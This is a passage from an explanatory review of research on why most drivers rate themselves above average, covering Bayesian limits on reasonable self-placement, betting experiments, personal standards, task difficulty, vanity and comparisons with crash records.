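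Real accidents are much rarer than this, so a clean record is weaker evidence. In the 1960s Burg collected the records of Californian drivers. If their expected accident rates followed a gamma distribution, about 460 of the safer 500 drivers in every 1,000 would have a clean record after three years, and so would about 340 of the other 500. A driver who knew only that he had gone three years without an accident could therefore put his chance of being in the safer half at 460 in 800, or about 58 percent.

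About 80 percent of Burg's drivers had a clean accident record. Those drivers could correctly say "I am probably in the safer half", though the chance of it being true would be only slightly above 50 percent. After six years, a driver with a clean record would have about a 64 percent chance of being in the safer half, but only two thirds of drivers would still have a clean record.

### How sure can 80 percent of drivers be?

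Suppose that a share *y* of a large group believe that they are in the top *x* of the group, each with a probability of at least *q*. Benoît and Dubra prove that reasonable people who know how skill is distributed in the group can hold these beliefs if and only if

qy ≤ x

If the beliefs are well founded, at least a fraction *q* of the people who hold them are right on average. At least *qy* of the group must then be in the top *x*, so *qy* cannot be greater than *x*.

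Benoît and colleagues illustrate this with ten people about to take a math test. If seven of them each had at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, an average of at least 3.5 people would have to finish in three places, which is impossible. But six people could reasonably think they had such a chance. Suppose six have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four stopped at high school. The six can expect to take the first six places, and if nothing else is known about them, each has an even chance of being in the top three.

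For 80 percent of drivers to believe that they are in the top half, *q* can be at most 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. In the earlier example of the examiner's letters, if the better 50 of 100 drivers and a random 30 of the others received one, those 80 would each believe with 62.5 percent confidence that they were in the top half.

The limit applies to the average confidence of the 80 percent, so some of them can be more confident if others are less so. For example, 20 drivers in 100 could be certain that they were in the better half if another 60 thought their chances were even.

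The larger the majority, the less confident its members can be. Among Svenson's Swedish students, 69 percent ranked their skill above the median, so the limit on their confidence is 73 percent. For his American students, 93 percent of whom did so, the limit is only 54 percent. If drivers knew exactly how good they were, *q* would be 1, and no more than half could put themselves in the top half.

The 80 percent figure is therefore compatible with good reasoning if it counts people who think they are probably better than most drivers. But if the same people were each 90 percent sure, 72 percent of all drivers would have to be in the better half for their confidence to be accurate. Only 50 percent can be, so at least some of them would be more confident than their evidence allowed.

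### The "at most twice" rule

Svenson's students chose a box, such as 81–90 percent, without saying how sure they were. The theorem still applies if each answered with the median of his beliefs, the position he thought he was as likely to be above as below. A driver who puts himself in the top 20 percent this way believes he has at least an even chance of being there, so *q* is one half and the theorem becomes *y* ≤ 2*x*.

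The share of people who can reasonably put themselves in a top group is therefore at most twice the share who can belong to it. Up to 20 percent can reasonably place themselves in the top tenth, 40 percent in the top fifth, 50 percent in the top quarter and 60 percent in the top 30 percent. Everyone, or almost everyone, can reasonably claim to be in the top half, so the result of a survey that counts only the drivers who rate themselves above the median can never exceed the limit.

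The table applies the rule to the 1981 survey and to the replication by Koppel and colleagues.

| Drivers | Rated | In the top 20 percent (limit 40) | In the top 30 percent (limit 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1981 | Safety | 23 | 51 |
| United States, 1981 | Safety | at least 50 | 82.5 |
| United States, 1981 | Skill | 46.3 | at least 46.3 |
| United States, 2019, Svenson's boxes | Safety | 46.5 | 70.7 |
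| United States, 2019, Svenson's boxes | Skill | 34.5 | 60.7 |
| United States, 2019, with "50% (average)" | Safety | 42.7 | 69.3 |
| United States, 2019, with "50% (average)" | Skill | 26.5 | 52.0 |

Both Swedish groups satisfy the rule. More than three quarters of the Swedes who rated their safety put themselves above the median, but too few claimed the highest ranks to break it. Only 5.7 percent put themselves in the top tenth, less than the 10 percent who can actually be there.

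The American students exceed the rule's limit on both questions, narrowly for skill and widely for safety. For skill, 19 of 41 put themselves in the top 20 percent, when the limit is about 16. Benoît and Dubra point out that this is 6 percentage points too many, not 26. Chance could easily produce such an excess, because the rule limits the expected share in a large population, and a small group may happen to contain more people with encouraging evidence. For safety, 33 of 40 put themselves in the top 30 percent, when the limit is 24. If the students were a random sample of a population that obeyed the rule, the odds against a result that high would be several hundred to one.

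The replication had similar results, with ten times as many people per question. With Svenson's boxes, drivers exceeded the limits for safety in the top 20, 30 and 40 percent. For skill, 60.7 percent of 405 people was over the limit by only three people. With the "50% (average)" option, the skill ratings were well within the limits, but the safety ratings still exceeded them, most clearly in the top 30 percent. The evidence for overplacement is therefore stronger for safety than for skill, even though similar shares of drivers ranked themselves above the median on each.

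### If drivers answer with an average

The rule depends on people reporting the median of their beliefs, and they may not. Benoît and Dubra give the example of a woman who has to rank her reaction time. She knows that reaction times in the population are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 second, in steps of a tenth, so that each time corresponds to one decile. Her beliefs about her own time are:

| Reaction time (seconds) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
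|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 16% | 16% | 16% | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| Decile (10 is fastest) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

She has a 52 percent chance of a time of 0.4 seconds or better, so her median estimate puts her in the seventh decile. Her mean estimate is 0.462 seconds, which rounds to 0.5 and puts her in the sixth. Her single most likely time, 0.3 seconds, puts her in the eighth. All three answers are reasonable, and a researcher who sees only the decile cannot tell whether she based it on her median, her mean or her most likely time.

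If people report the mean, the "at most twice" rule no longer holds. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers would score 50 on a test and 10 would score 100, but none of them has any idea which group they are in. Each driver's expected score is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55, so all 100 could say that their expected score is higher than the scores of 90 percent of the group. Benoît and Dubra prove that, for a suitable distribution of skill and suitable evidence, reasonable people who report means could produce any set of decile answers.

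This defense helps drivers less if safety means a low accident rate. In the example, a few drivers who are far better than the rest raise the expected score, but the extreme accident rates belong to the most dangerous drivers. Burg's drivers with three accident-free years had an expected rate of about 0.20 accidents per three years. Under the gamma distribution, about 55 percent of all drivers had a lower rate. A driver with that record who compared his expected rate with other drivers' rates would therefore put himself slightly below the median for safety, although he had a 58 percent chance of being above it.

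The same method gives the largest share of drivers who could reasonably claim to be in the top 30 percent for safety. If accident rates are exponentially distributed, which is close to what Burg's records imply, the driver at the edge of the safest 30 percent has about 0.36 times the mean rate. The safest 56 percent of drivers, as a group, also average 0.36 times the mean. So at most about 56 percent of drivers could have evidence that put their expected rate in the top 30 percent. This is lower than the 60 percent limit based on the median, and far lower than the 82.5 percent of American students who made this claim.

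A driver might instead think in terms of years between accidents. The long tail would then be at the safe end, and the defense would work again. Skill has no natural unit, so there is no way to rule this out.

For rating scales, such as "far below average" to "far above average", the test is by contrast valid only if people report means. Benoît and Dubra show that if "average" refers to the population mean and everyone reports the mean of his beliefs, a reasonable group's ratings must average to the middle of the scale, however unsure its members are. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot explain why the average ratings for both safety and skill were well above the middle of the seven-point scale that Koppel and colleagues used.

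But the ratings have to balance only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Benoît and Dubra imagine two drummers who agree that one of them keeps time accurately 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. If they rate themselves against each other on a scale from −5 to 5, the better one might choose 4 and the worse one −2. Their ratings average 1 rather than 0, but neither drummer is wrong about who is better or by how much.

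### Possible is not actual

The theorem shows what reasonable people could believe if they had the most convenient evidence. It doesn't show that drivers have such evidence or use it well. Benoît and Dubra accept this and do not argue that drivers judge themselves correctly.

Some answers pass the "at most twice" rule but would require very odd evidence. Suppose half of a group put themselves in the top quarter and the other half put themselves in the second quarter. For the first half to have an even chance of being right, they must include everyone who really belongs in the top quarter. For the other half to have the same chance, they must include everyone who really belongs in the second quarter. The drivers in the bottom half of the group would then be split equally between the two claims, so half of them would have received better news about their driving than anyone in the second quarter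 had. Benoît and Dubra show that reasonable people could not give answers close to these if better drivers tend to get better news.

Better drivers do have better accident records on average, but the records aren't strong enough evidence to support high rankings. Under the gamma distribution for Burg's drivers, a driver with three accident-free years has only a 36 percent chance of being in the safest 30 percent. A driver would need between 11 and 12 accident-free years to have an even chance, and only about half of drivers would have a record that good. Half of the American students were 22 or younger, so they can't have been driving that long.

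But drivers know more about themselves than the state does. They remember minor accidents that nobody reported. If only a third of accidents reach the official record, about four years without any accident would be as informative as those 11 or 12 years, though again only about half of drivers would manage it. Drivers also know about their near misses, eyesight and reflexes. In principle, such evidence could justify up to 60 percent of drivers in claiming the top 30 percent, but not 82.5 percent, or the 70.7 percent in the replication, if drivers reported medians.

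Even a clear failure of the rule doesn't prove that drivers are biased, because the theorem assumes that they know how skill is distributed among other people. A driver who finds driving easy may be unusually good, or driving may be easy for everyone. If he gives himself part of the credit and driving is easy for everyone, he will rank himself too high without reasoning badly. This would fit Moore and Healy's results for easy tasks in general.

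This excuse is weaker for driving than for an unfamiliar quiz. People see other drivers every day and have years to learn that most trips end safely. But they can't see how often those drivers have accidents, and careless drivers are easier to notice than careful ones.

### Betting on a quiz

A survey can avoid the confusion between means and medians by asking people to choose between bets. In 2009, Benoît and colleagues reported an experiment with 129 people recruited through a research website at Carnegie Mellon University. The participants saw sample questions from an easy quiz of math and logic puzzles. Before taking the quiz, they made three choices between winning $10 if their score was high enough and winning $10 if they drew a blue chip from a bag.

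| Score needed to win | Chance of drawing a blue chip | Most who could reasonably bet on their score | Actually bet on their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | almost all | 74% |
| Top 30 percent | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Top half | 60% | 83% | 64% |

The 74 percent who bet on finishing in the top half showed only that they thought their chances were at least even, though such results are usually read as showing that the group was overconfident. Many were not at all sure they would finish there, since 22 percent of them switched to the bag when it offered a 60 percent chance instead. In the two choices that could have revealed overplacement, fewer people bet on their scores than the theorem allows.

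The researchers had tried to draw out overconfidence. They advertised the experiment as "Test yourself" and told some participants that the test measured intelligence and that intelligent people tend to earn more and live longer. Telling them this did not make them bet on themselves more often, but it lowered their average score from 18 correct answers out of 20 to 16.6.

Passing the test did not prove that the participants had judged themselves well. Benoît and colleagues illustrate this with a Japanese vocabulary test taken by one Japanese person and nine people who know no Japanese. Only the Japanese speaker has good reason to bet on finishing in the top half. If three people make that bet, the group looks modest because fewer than half expect to be in the top half, but at least two of the three are overplacing themselves.

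Detecting this kind of mistake requires knowing how people actually performed. When the researchers added the quiz scores to their analysis, they reached a different conclusion. If people bet on finishing in the top 30 percent because they think they have at least an even chance, at least half of them should succeed. Benoît and colleagues found that only 22 of the 67 people who made this bet did, or 33 percent. That is hardly better than the 30 percent expected from people picked at random, and a reasonable group would do so badly less than 1 percent of the time. Of those who bet on finishing in the top half rather than take a 60 percent chance, 55 percent succeeded, a shortfall small enough to be bad luck.

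In a second experiment, 74 people took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on the real one. The payment rule gave them the best chance of winning $10 if they stated their true estimate. A computer drew a percentage at random. If it was lower than the participant's estimate, the participant won the $10 by finishing in the top half. Otherwise, the participant entered a lottery for the $10, with the drawn percentage as the chance of winning.

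A reasonable group's stated chances of being in the top half must average 50 percent, however much or little its members know, for the same reason that the 450 drivers' beliefs matched the truth on average. The menu offered only even numbers, so rounding up could have raised the average to almost 52 percent, but the actual average was 67 percent.

Most of the excess came from people with middling results on the practice quiz. The 31 who had answered all five questions correctly put their chance of finishing in the top half at 71 percent on average, and 71 percent of them did. The 36 who had answered three or four correctly had evidence that they were not among the best, but they still put their chance at just under 70 percent on average, and only about 40 percent of them finished in the top half.

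The published version of the two experiments, which appeared in 2015, concludes that people overplace themselves on easy quizzes and that their uncertainty cannot explain it. The experiments are better evidence of overplacement than a survey can provide, but they are not conclusive. In the second experiment, a participant who overstated his chance of finishing in the top half by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, so flattering himself cost little. Some people also like to bet on themselves because it gives them a feeling of control. Still, 74 percent of people bet on finishing in the top half in the first experiment, and 73 percent put their chance above 50 percent in the second, which suggests that the lower cost of exaggerating in the second experiment did not make much difference.

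The comparison with actual scores also has a weakness. People may correctly believe that they reason well, but if the quiz is so easy that a careless slip decides who finishes in the top 30 percent, many of them will lose their bets because they misjudged the quiz rather than their own ability. In the first experiment, 33 of the 129 participants scored exactly 19 out of 20, so the researchers had to divide the last places in the top 30 percent among them by calculation.

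### Asking for the whole belief

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, asked people how likely they were to rank in each tenth of the group, instead of asking for a single position. For example, someone might give themselves a 30 percent chance of being in the top tenth, a 25 percent chance of being in the next tenth, and so on. This removes the doubt about whether an answer is the mean or the median of a person's beliefs. It also allows a stricter test, because if the group is reasonable, the chances its members give themselves must average 10 percent for each tenth.

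In several domains and tasks, the participants' beliefs did not meet this standard. They showed considerable overplacement, both as individuals and as a group, and Merkle and Weber conclude that a psychological bias is responsible. Benoît and colleagues consider their test proper, but note that participants may not have found its formula for rewarding accuracy intuitive.

Other researchers have had mixed results. According to Benoît and colleagues, a 2013 study by Burks and others also found overplacement with a valid test, but Clark and Friesen found none in 2008, and Moore and Healy found none either. Moore and Healy did find that people ranked themselves wrongly on easy tasks, but these rankings are not overplacement in the narrower sense if the evidence people had supported them. Benoît and colleagues say that it is still unclear how common overplacement is and how large it is.

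It's also uncertain how far results from quizzes apply to driving. Quiz-takers know that they will soon get a score, which may discourage them from flattering themselves. Drivers seldom get such feedback, so they may flatter themselves more. But the lack of feedback also leaves more room for honest error. If fewer people rated themselves above average on skills that are easy to measure, either explanation could account for it.

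Neither Svenson nor Koppel and colleagues asked drivers how sure they were of their answers. Researchers could ask a random sample of drivers how likely they are to be among the safer half of drivers in their state. If the average answer were well above 50 percent, as it was in the quiz experiment, uncertainty about their own driving could not explain it. If 80 percent of drivers said "about 60 percent" and the rest said "about 10 percent", the average would be 50 percent, and the majority placing themselves in the safer half would not be evidence of overplacement.

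## What do drivers compare when they rate themselves?

Drivers seem to compare their own driving, which they know well and which usually goes smoothly, with a vaguer and less favorable idea of how everyone else drives. They also disagree about what good driving is, so two drivers can each be better than the other by their own standards. But drivers who had to use a common standard still placed themselves near the 70th percentile, so that disagreement explains only a small part of their high ratings.

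### Each by his own standard

Suppose one driver never speeds and always leaves a long gap, but needs three attempts to park. Another parks in one go and merges smoothly, but follows too closely. If the first thinks good driving is mostly caution and the second thinks it is mostly handling, each can truthfully say he is the better driver. Only half of drivers can be in the top half of a single ranking, but if each driver ranks everyone by his own standards, any number of them can correctly place themselves in the top half.

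In *Ambiguity and self-evaluation* (1989), Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people were more inclined to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on precise ones. People can define a vague trait, such as sophistication, in the way that favours them most, while a precise one, such as punctuality, means much the same to everyone. "Good driver" is vague because it has no agreed definition.

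Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94 percent of college professors said they did above-average work. They say this can't be true, and blame self-serving definitions of success. But if good teachers judge by teaching and good researchers by research, nearly all the professors could be right.

People may also adjust their definitions to fit their opinion of themselves. In *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (Dunning and McElwee, 1995), people who called themselves dominant defined dominance mainly by its desirable side, while those who did not defined it mainly by its undesirable side. When the researchers led people to describe themselves in a different, flattering way, they tended to change their definition of the trait too. A driver who parks well might likewise define good driving by parking.

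Economists have shown that people can rate themselves above others by their own measure without any such adjustment. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers people who disagree about which actions work best and each choose the one they think most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action they overestimate than one they underestimate.

For example, suppose that hanging back in heavy traffic and keeping up with the flow each deserve 50 points out of 100 for safety. Each driver guesses a score for each style, and each guess is equally likely to be 40 or 60. He then adopts the style he scored higher, or either one if they tie. He underrates his own style only if he gave both styles 40, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of drivers overrate their own style, and nobody thinks the other style is better than his own.

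Van den Steen (2002) points out in *Skill or Luck?* that the same reasoning explains why each person in a group may think he is the best. Van den Steen adds that such people credit their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck more than an outsider would, which makes it harder for them to learn. A driver who thinks his style is the safest will tend to blame a crash on bad luck and keep driving the same way.

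Santos-Pinto and Sobel's *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (2005) applies a more general version of the argument to driving. City drivers care about parking and drivers in cold places care about controlling a car on ice, so they practice different things. Drivers then judge everyone by the skill they have practiced most.

A simple case of their model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose city drivers score a driver's ability as 2√p + √i, where p is hours of parking practice and i is hours of practice on ice, while northern drivers use √p + 2√i. With 100 hours to practice, a city driver scores highest by his own formula if he spends 80 on parking and 20 on ice, and a northern driver does the reverse. The city driver then gives himself 22.4 points and the northern driver 17.9, while the northern driver gives himself 22.4 and the city driver 17.9. The northern driver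 would need about 156 hours of practice, split in the same proportions, for the city driver to consider him an equal.

If half of drivers are of each type and their practice time is spread evenly from 100 to 200 hours, every driver with more than about 117 hours scores above the median on their own formula. That is 83 percent of drivers, and none of them is mistaken about how well anyone parks or drives on ice.

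Disagreement about standards produces this majority only if people get better at the skills they value, or value the skills they are already good at. If skills were unrelated to standards, each person's standard would be as likely to lower their rank as to raise it, so about half would rank themselves in the top half. Santos-Pinto and Sobel show that the effect grows with the number of skills involved and with how much people disagree about them.

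### Drivers who used a common standard

Roy and Liersch (2013), in *I am a better driver than you think*, tested whether drivers use personal standards and whether they know they do. In four experiments, 638 students at the University of California, San Diego, rated their driving on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "better than half the other people". They also estimated where others would place them. The table gives the average answers. In the first experiment, the gap is 0.1 off the difference between the other two figures because of rounding.

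| Experiment | What the students rated | Students | Own rating | Expected from others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving in general | 88 | 70.4 | 65.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Driving in general | 79 | 66.6 | 60.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | One specific skill | 87 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Driving in general | 101 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 | Driving in general, after reading an expert standard | 101 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
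| 3 | Driving by the expert standard | 102 | 69.3 | 68.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Driving in general | 80 | 66.3 | 60.7 | 5.6 |

In the first experiment, students expected others to rate them about five points lower than they rated themselves. They also ranked seven skills (alertness, patience, checking blind spots, using mirrors, braking, speeding and signaling) by importance, first in their own view and then as they thought others would. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean students expected others to rank the skills exactly as they did.

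The students then rated themselves on each skill. Their ratings averaged 81 for the skill they considered most important and 63 for the least important. When Roy and Liersch sorted the same ratings by what each student thought other people valued, the averages were 76 and 72. So students thought they were best at the things they cared about, as they would if they were judging by personal standards. The ratings don't show whether students had practiced what they valued or had come to value what they did well.

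In the second experiment, some students rated their driving in general and others rated only one of the seven skills. Among those who rated a single skill, the gap between their own rating and the one they expected others to give them was smaller, at 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. But the difference between the two groups could also be chance, so this is weak evidence that asking about a specific skill matters. Roy and Liersch suggest that even "patient" or "alert" may mean different things to different people.

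The third experiment was a stronger test because it gave some students a standard. Two of the three groups read a list of ten points of good driving from the National Safety Council, an American safety organization. The points included making sure passengers wear seat belts, not tailgating and not racing another car during a merge. Students who only read the list expected others to disagree with them as much as students who had not seen it did. This gap closed only in the group that the researchers told to use the list when rating themselves.

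Students who used the common standard still placed themselves above the midpoint, at 69.3 on average, compared with 72.4 for those who used their own standards. The 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Chance may have hidden part of the effect, but the common standard is unlikely to have lowered ratings by more than about 8 points, and students who used their own standards placed themselves 22 points above the midpoint. Personal standards are therefore a better explanation of why drivers expect others to disagree with them than of why drivers rate themselves so highly.

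A stricter standard might have made more difference. The last point on the list is to be "cautious, aware and responsible", which drivers can interpret in different ways. Most of the other points are easy to follow, so a student could honestly give himself full marks and forget that most other drivers would get them too.

In the last experiment, students also said whose rating was correct. Of the 80 students, 44 expected others to rate them lower than they rated themselves. Of those 44, 20 thought only their own rating was correct, 17 said both were and 7 said the others' was, so most accepted that the others could be right. But on average, students still expected other people to place them at the 60th percentile or higher.

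Roy and Liersch did not measure anyone's driving, and they note that the students may really have been better than average. That is hard to believe, because the students were young and were comparing themselves with drivers in general.

Some personal standards are worse than others for judging safety. Roy and Liersch imagine a driver who thinks running red lights without causing harm shows his skill. They cite an estimate that 20 percent of fatal crashes involved drivers who disobeyed traffic signals. Racing drivers may reasonably judge driving by car control, but that standard doesn't measure how often they crash.

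### Easy skills and hard ones

People do not rate themselves above average at everything. In Kruger's *Lake Wobegon be gone!* (1999), 37 Cornell students estimated their percentile among their classmates for eight abilities. They put themselves above the middle for four easy ones, including driving, and well below it for chess, juggling and computer programming.

*Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022) repeated the study with 756 American online workers. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman excluded 65 people under rules they had set in advance and randomly assigned the rest to three groups. One group of 240 rated the original abilities. The other two groups rated easier or harder versions, such as juggling two balls or four. The table gives the average percentile that people assigned themselves.

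| Ability | Kruger, 1999 | Replication | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 55.8 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 40.6 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 48.9 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 | 59.7 | 40.8 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 41.9 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 39.7 |
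| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 | 49.6 | 45.4 |

Driving had the highest average in Kruger's study and the second highest in the replication, and the two figures are almost identical. The easier version was driving an automatic car in one's own country. The average fell to 40.6 for the harder version, which was driving a manual car in a foreign country where people drive on the other side of the road.

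American online workers expected to do worse than others at driving on the unfamiliar side of the road with manual gears. Nearly all of them would find this hard, so the difficulty gave none of them much reason to expect to do worse than the rest. They apparently thought about how badly they would drive and forgot that the others would have the same trouble. If people on familiar roads think about how well they drive and forget that others also find it easy, they will rank themselves too high.

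Kruger's measure of difficulty has a weakness. A separate group of 39 students rated their own skill at each ability, not how hard it was, and he counted an ability as difficult if they thought they were bad at it. It is therefore not very surprising that similar students also ranked themselves low on those abilities.

Korbmacher and colleagues asked people directly how difficult each ability was, and the pattern held across the eight abilities, but less neatly. People rated driving 5.2 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very difficult), close to the middle. They rated saving money as harder than telling jokes, yet ranked themselves higher at it. Their rankings may depend on how well they think they do something, which is affected by practice as well as difficulty.

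### Attention and information

Kruger argues that when people compare themselves with others, they start from their own skill and make too little allowance for everyone else's. In both studies, people's ratings of their own driving skill strongly predicted the percentile they chose, while their ratings of other people's skill had little influence. In the replication, the weights were 0.85 for their own skill and −0.11 for other people's. If people simply subtracted others' skill from their own, the two weights would be similar in size and opposite in sign, provided that both ratings varied equally.

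Another result from the replication supports this account. Across the eight easier abilities, people rated their own skill at 6.64 out of 10 on average and other people's at 6.59. They still placed themselves at the 59th percentile, even though the two ratings were almost equal.

People can have good reasons to concentrate on themselves when they make comparisons. They usually know much more about their own abilities than about anyone else's, and it makes sense to give reliable information more weight. Moore and Small (2007) argue that this difference in knowledge is enough to explain why people think they are above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. Someone who does exceptionally well can reasonably guess that others did less well, and someone who does very badly can reasonably guess that others did better.

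Moore and Healy turned this idea into a model. A person's score on a task is the average score plus a personal difference from that average. Before trying the task, he expects to score m, and expects the same of everyone else. Afterwards he has an impression, y, of how well he did. The impression is right on average but imprecise. His best estimates are then:

- his own score: m + w(y − m), where w = (D + P)/(D + P + N)
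- other people's average score: m + u(y − m), where u = D/(D + P + N)

D is the variance in how easy the task might turn out to be, P is the variance between people, and N is the variance of the errors in his impression. Since u is smaller than w, he adjusts his estimate of others less than his estimate of himself. (Moore and Healy's article gives u in the formula where w belongs, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect their argument.)

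Suppose a learner expects people to score 5 out of 10 at driving, but finds it so easy that he seems to score 9. If D and P are 2 and N is 1, then w is 0.8 and u is 0.4. He should estimate his own score as 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2 and other people's average as 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.6. If everyone really scores 9, he has underestimated himself by 0.8 and others by 2.4, so he ranks himself too high. Everyone else will reason the same way, so they will all think they are better than average. If they had all seemed to score 1, they would all think they were worse than average.

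Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes. The students earned more for outscoring others and for accurately predicting their own score and a randomly chosen participant's. The advertisement was for "Tons o' Trivia", which might have attracted people who thought they were good at quizzes. But before seeing the questions, the students expected that they and the other person would each get an average of 5.36 answers right.

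Their opinions changed after they took a quiz. On easy quizzes, where the average score was 8.86, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 and overrated themselves relative to the other person by 0.48. On hard quizzes, where the average was 0.71, they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 but underrated themselves relative to the other person by 1.36. On medium quizzes, both errors averaged close to zero. The errors did not shrink over the 18 rounds, although the students learned both scores after every round.

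Attention to oneself cannot easily explain these results, because the students never directly compared themselves with anyone. They estimated two scores separately, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. But Moore and Healy concede that their model doesn't explain why such effects are usually stronger when people make the comparison themselves. Each account probably explains part of the effect.

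The model also explains some results from surveys of drivers. Moore and Healy cite a 1998 study by Rutter, Quine and Albery in which new drivers, who still found driving difficult, thought they were worse than average. In DeJoy's 1989 study, students were more optimistic about accidents they considered controllable. The model predicts this too, because if accidents were pure chance, nobody could know more about their own future than about anyone else's.

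Its weak point is that drivers have years to correct their first impressions, whereas each of the 18 quizzes had new questions. Roy and Liersch point out that drivers also get criticism from passengers and from people who honk at them. However, such criticism doesn't tell drivers exactly where they rank among other drivers.

### "Average" as a low standard

Drivers may also be comparing themselves with someone worse than the median driver. In a 2017 study by Kim and others, cited by Korbmacher and colleagues, people took "average" to mean a level below the median for abilities they considered easy, and a level at or above the median for difficult ones. If people picture the average driver as someone at the 30th percentile, 70 percent of drivers can correctly say they are better.

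This could raise the numbers in polls that ask about "the average driver" without defining the term, but it can't explain the answers in percentiles. Roy and Liersch told their students what 50 meant, and the students still rated themselves between 66 and 72 on average for driving in general. In the survey by Koppel and colleagues, drivers claimed to be above the middle at least as often when the scale defined average as 50 percent as when it didn't.

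### The wish to think well of oneself

The most familiar explanation is vanity. Korbmacher and colleagues mention a 2014 study in which prisoners compared themselves with people outside prison on qualities such as kindness to others, and rated themselves above average on most. *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, a study of young Japanese adults, found that people who rated themselves more favorably on positive moral traits tended to have higher self-esteem and score higher on a test of self-deception. Vanity would produce these correlations, but people may also have high self-esteem because they have good qualities.

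If drivers were only boasting to the researcher, a reward for accuracy should make them more modest. Williams and Gilovich (2008), in *Do people really believe they are above average?*, offered participants a choice of two bets. One was that they had scored at least as high on a personality test as another participant picked at random. The other was a drawing in which the chance of winning matched the percentile they had given themselves. Someone who had knowingly exaggerated should have preferred the drawing, but participants were about equally willing to take either bet.

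In *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, Moore cites this study and Hoelzl and Rustichini's *Overconfident: Do you put your money on it?* (2005) as evidence that payment does not come close to eliminating overplacement. The quiz-takers in Moore and Healy's experiment and the participants in Benoît and colleagues' betting tests also had money at stake. These experiments suggest that most people mean what they say, though none of them was about driving.

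Payment can't rule out self-deception, because people who have fooled themselves will bet on their own ratings in good faith. Logg, Haran and Moore tested for self-deception differently in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?* (2018). If people deceive themselves to feel good, they should overrate themselves most on whatever they consider important. According to Moore's *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, they mostly didn't find this. People did rate themselves further above others on important things, but only when the skill and its measurement were vague. For instance, many people claimed to be more intelligent than others, but when they estimated their rank on an IQ test they had all taken, they overestimated it much less.

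Vanity is also a poor explanation for why people rank themselves below average at some skills, since it would be just as flattering to be good at chess. But the replication of Kruger's study gives it some support, because people considered the easy abilities more desirable than the hard ones. In the group that rated the original eight abilities, people ranked themselves higher on the more desirable ones even after Korbmacher and colleagues allowed for difficulty and for how skilled people thought they and others were, while difficulty made no separate difference. In the groups with easier and harder versions of the abilities, difficulty mattered and desirability did not.

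### Which explanation fits driving best?

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that people know little about other drivers and ordinary driving is easy. It explains why people who rank themselves above the middle at home expect to be below it on foreign roads. It also fits the survey by Sivak and colleagues in which 90 percent of Americans called themselves good drivers but only 30 percent said the same of the majority. Drivers' focus on themselves can't explain that difference, because they rated themselves and the majority in separate questions.

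In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 78 percent of American drivers said they were safer than others, but only 61 percent said they were more skillful. The ease of driving safely explains this gap better than drivers' use of their own standards to rate themselves. Most trips end without an accident, so nearly everyone has experience of driving safely, while skill brings to mind harder things such as handling a car on ice. Personal standards should inflate ratings of skill more than ratings of safety, because people can define skill in more ways.

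Vanity could explain the same difference if people would rather be safe than skillful. Safety is partly a moral matter, and people tend to rate their character more favorably than their abilities. Asking about something both admirable and hard, such as getting out of a skid, would help separate the two explanations. Vain drivers should claim to be better at it than others, while drivers misled by the ease of ordinary driving should not. Spolander's Swedish survey included that skill among its technical items, and the results were mixed. Experienced men rated themselves above average on most of the items, but women rated themselves below average on several.

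## Do self-ratings match crash records and driving tests?

Drivers' ratings of themselves are weakly related to their driving test results and hardly at all to their crash records. A survey percentage can prove that some drivers are wrong about themselves, but to identify them, researchers have to compare each driver's rating with a measurement of the same driver.

Elvik complains that the surveys asking drivers to compare themselves with the average collected no accident data from them. That is a fair criticism of Svenson's survey, but a few other studies did collect such data, including the 1965 study that helped to inspire Svenson.

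### Crash records

Preston and Harris asked 50 drivers hospitalized after accidents and 50 matched drivers without accident histories to rate their own driving. The two groups gave almost identical ratings, although the police held 34 of the 50 hospitalized drivers responsible for their accidents.

With only 50 people in each group, chance could have hidden a real difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. But if drivers had known their own risk, the two groups' self-ratings should have differed by more than that. If expected accident rates are roughly exponentially distributed, as Burg's records imply, drivers chosen because they have just had an accident are on average at the 75th percentile for risk. Matching the groups would have narrowed the gap, since it removes some of the reasons drivers' risks differ, but some gap should have remained. The study is therefore modest evidence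 that drivers didn't know how risky they were, or didn't have risk in mind when they rated themselves. It can't show that any one of the 34 was a bad driver, because good drivers can cause accidents too.

Marottoli and Richardson (1998), in *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers*, collected the kind of data that Elvik found missing. They interviewed 125 active drivers aged 77 and over in New Haven, Connecticut, and had about six years of information on their crashes, traffic violations and police stops. Most rated themselves above average for their age, and nobody chose below average. These ratings had no association with the drivers' histories, but people who drove more often and farther rated themselves higher.

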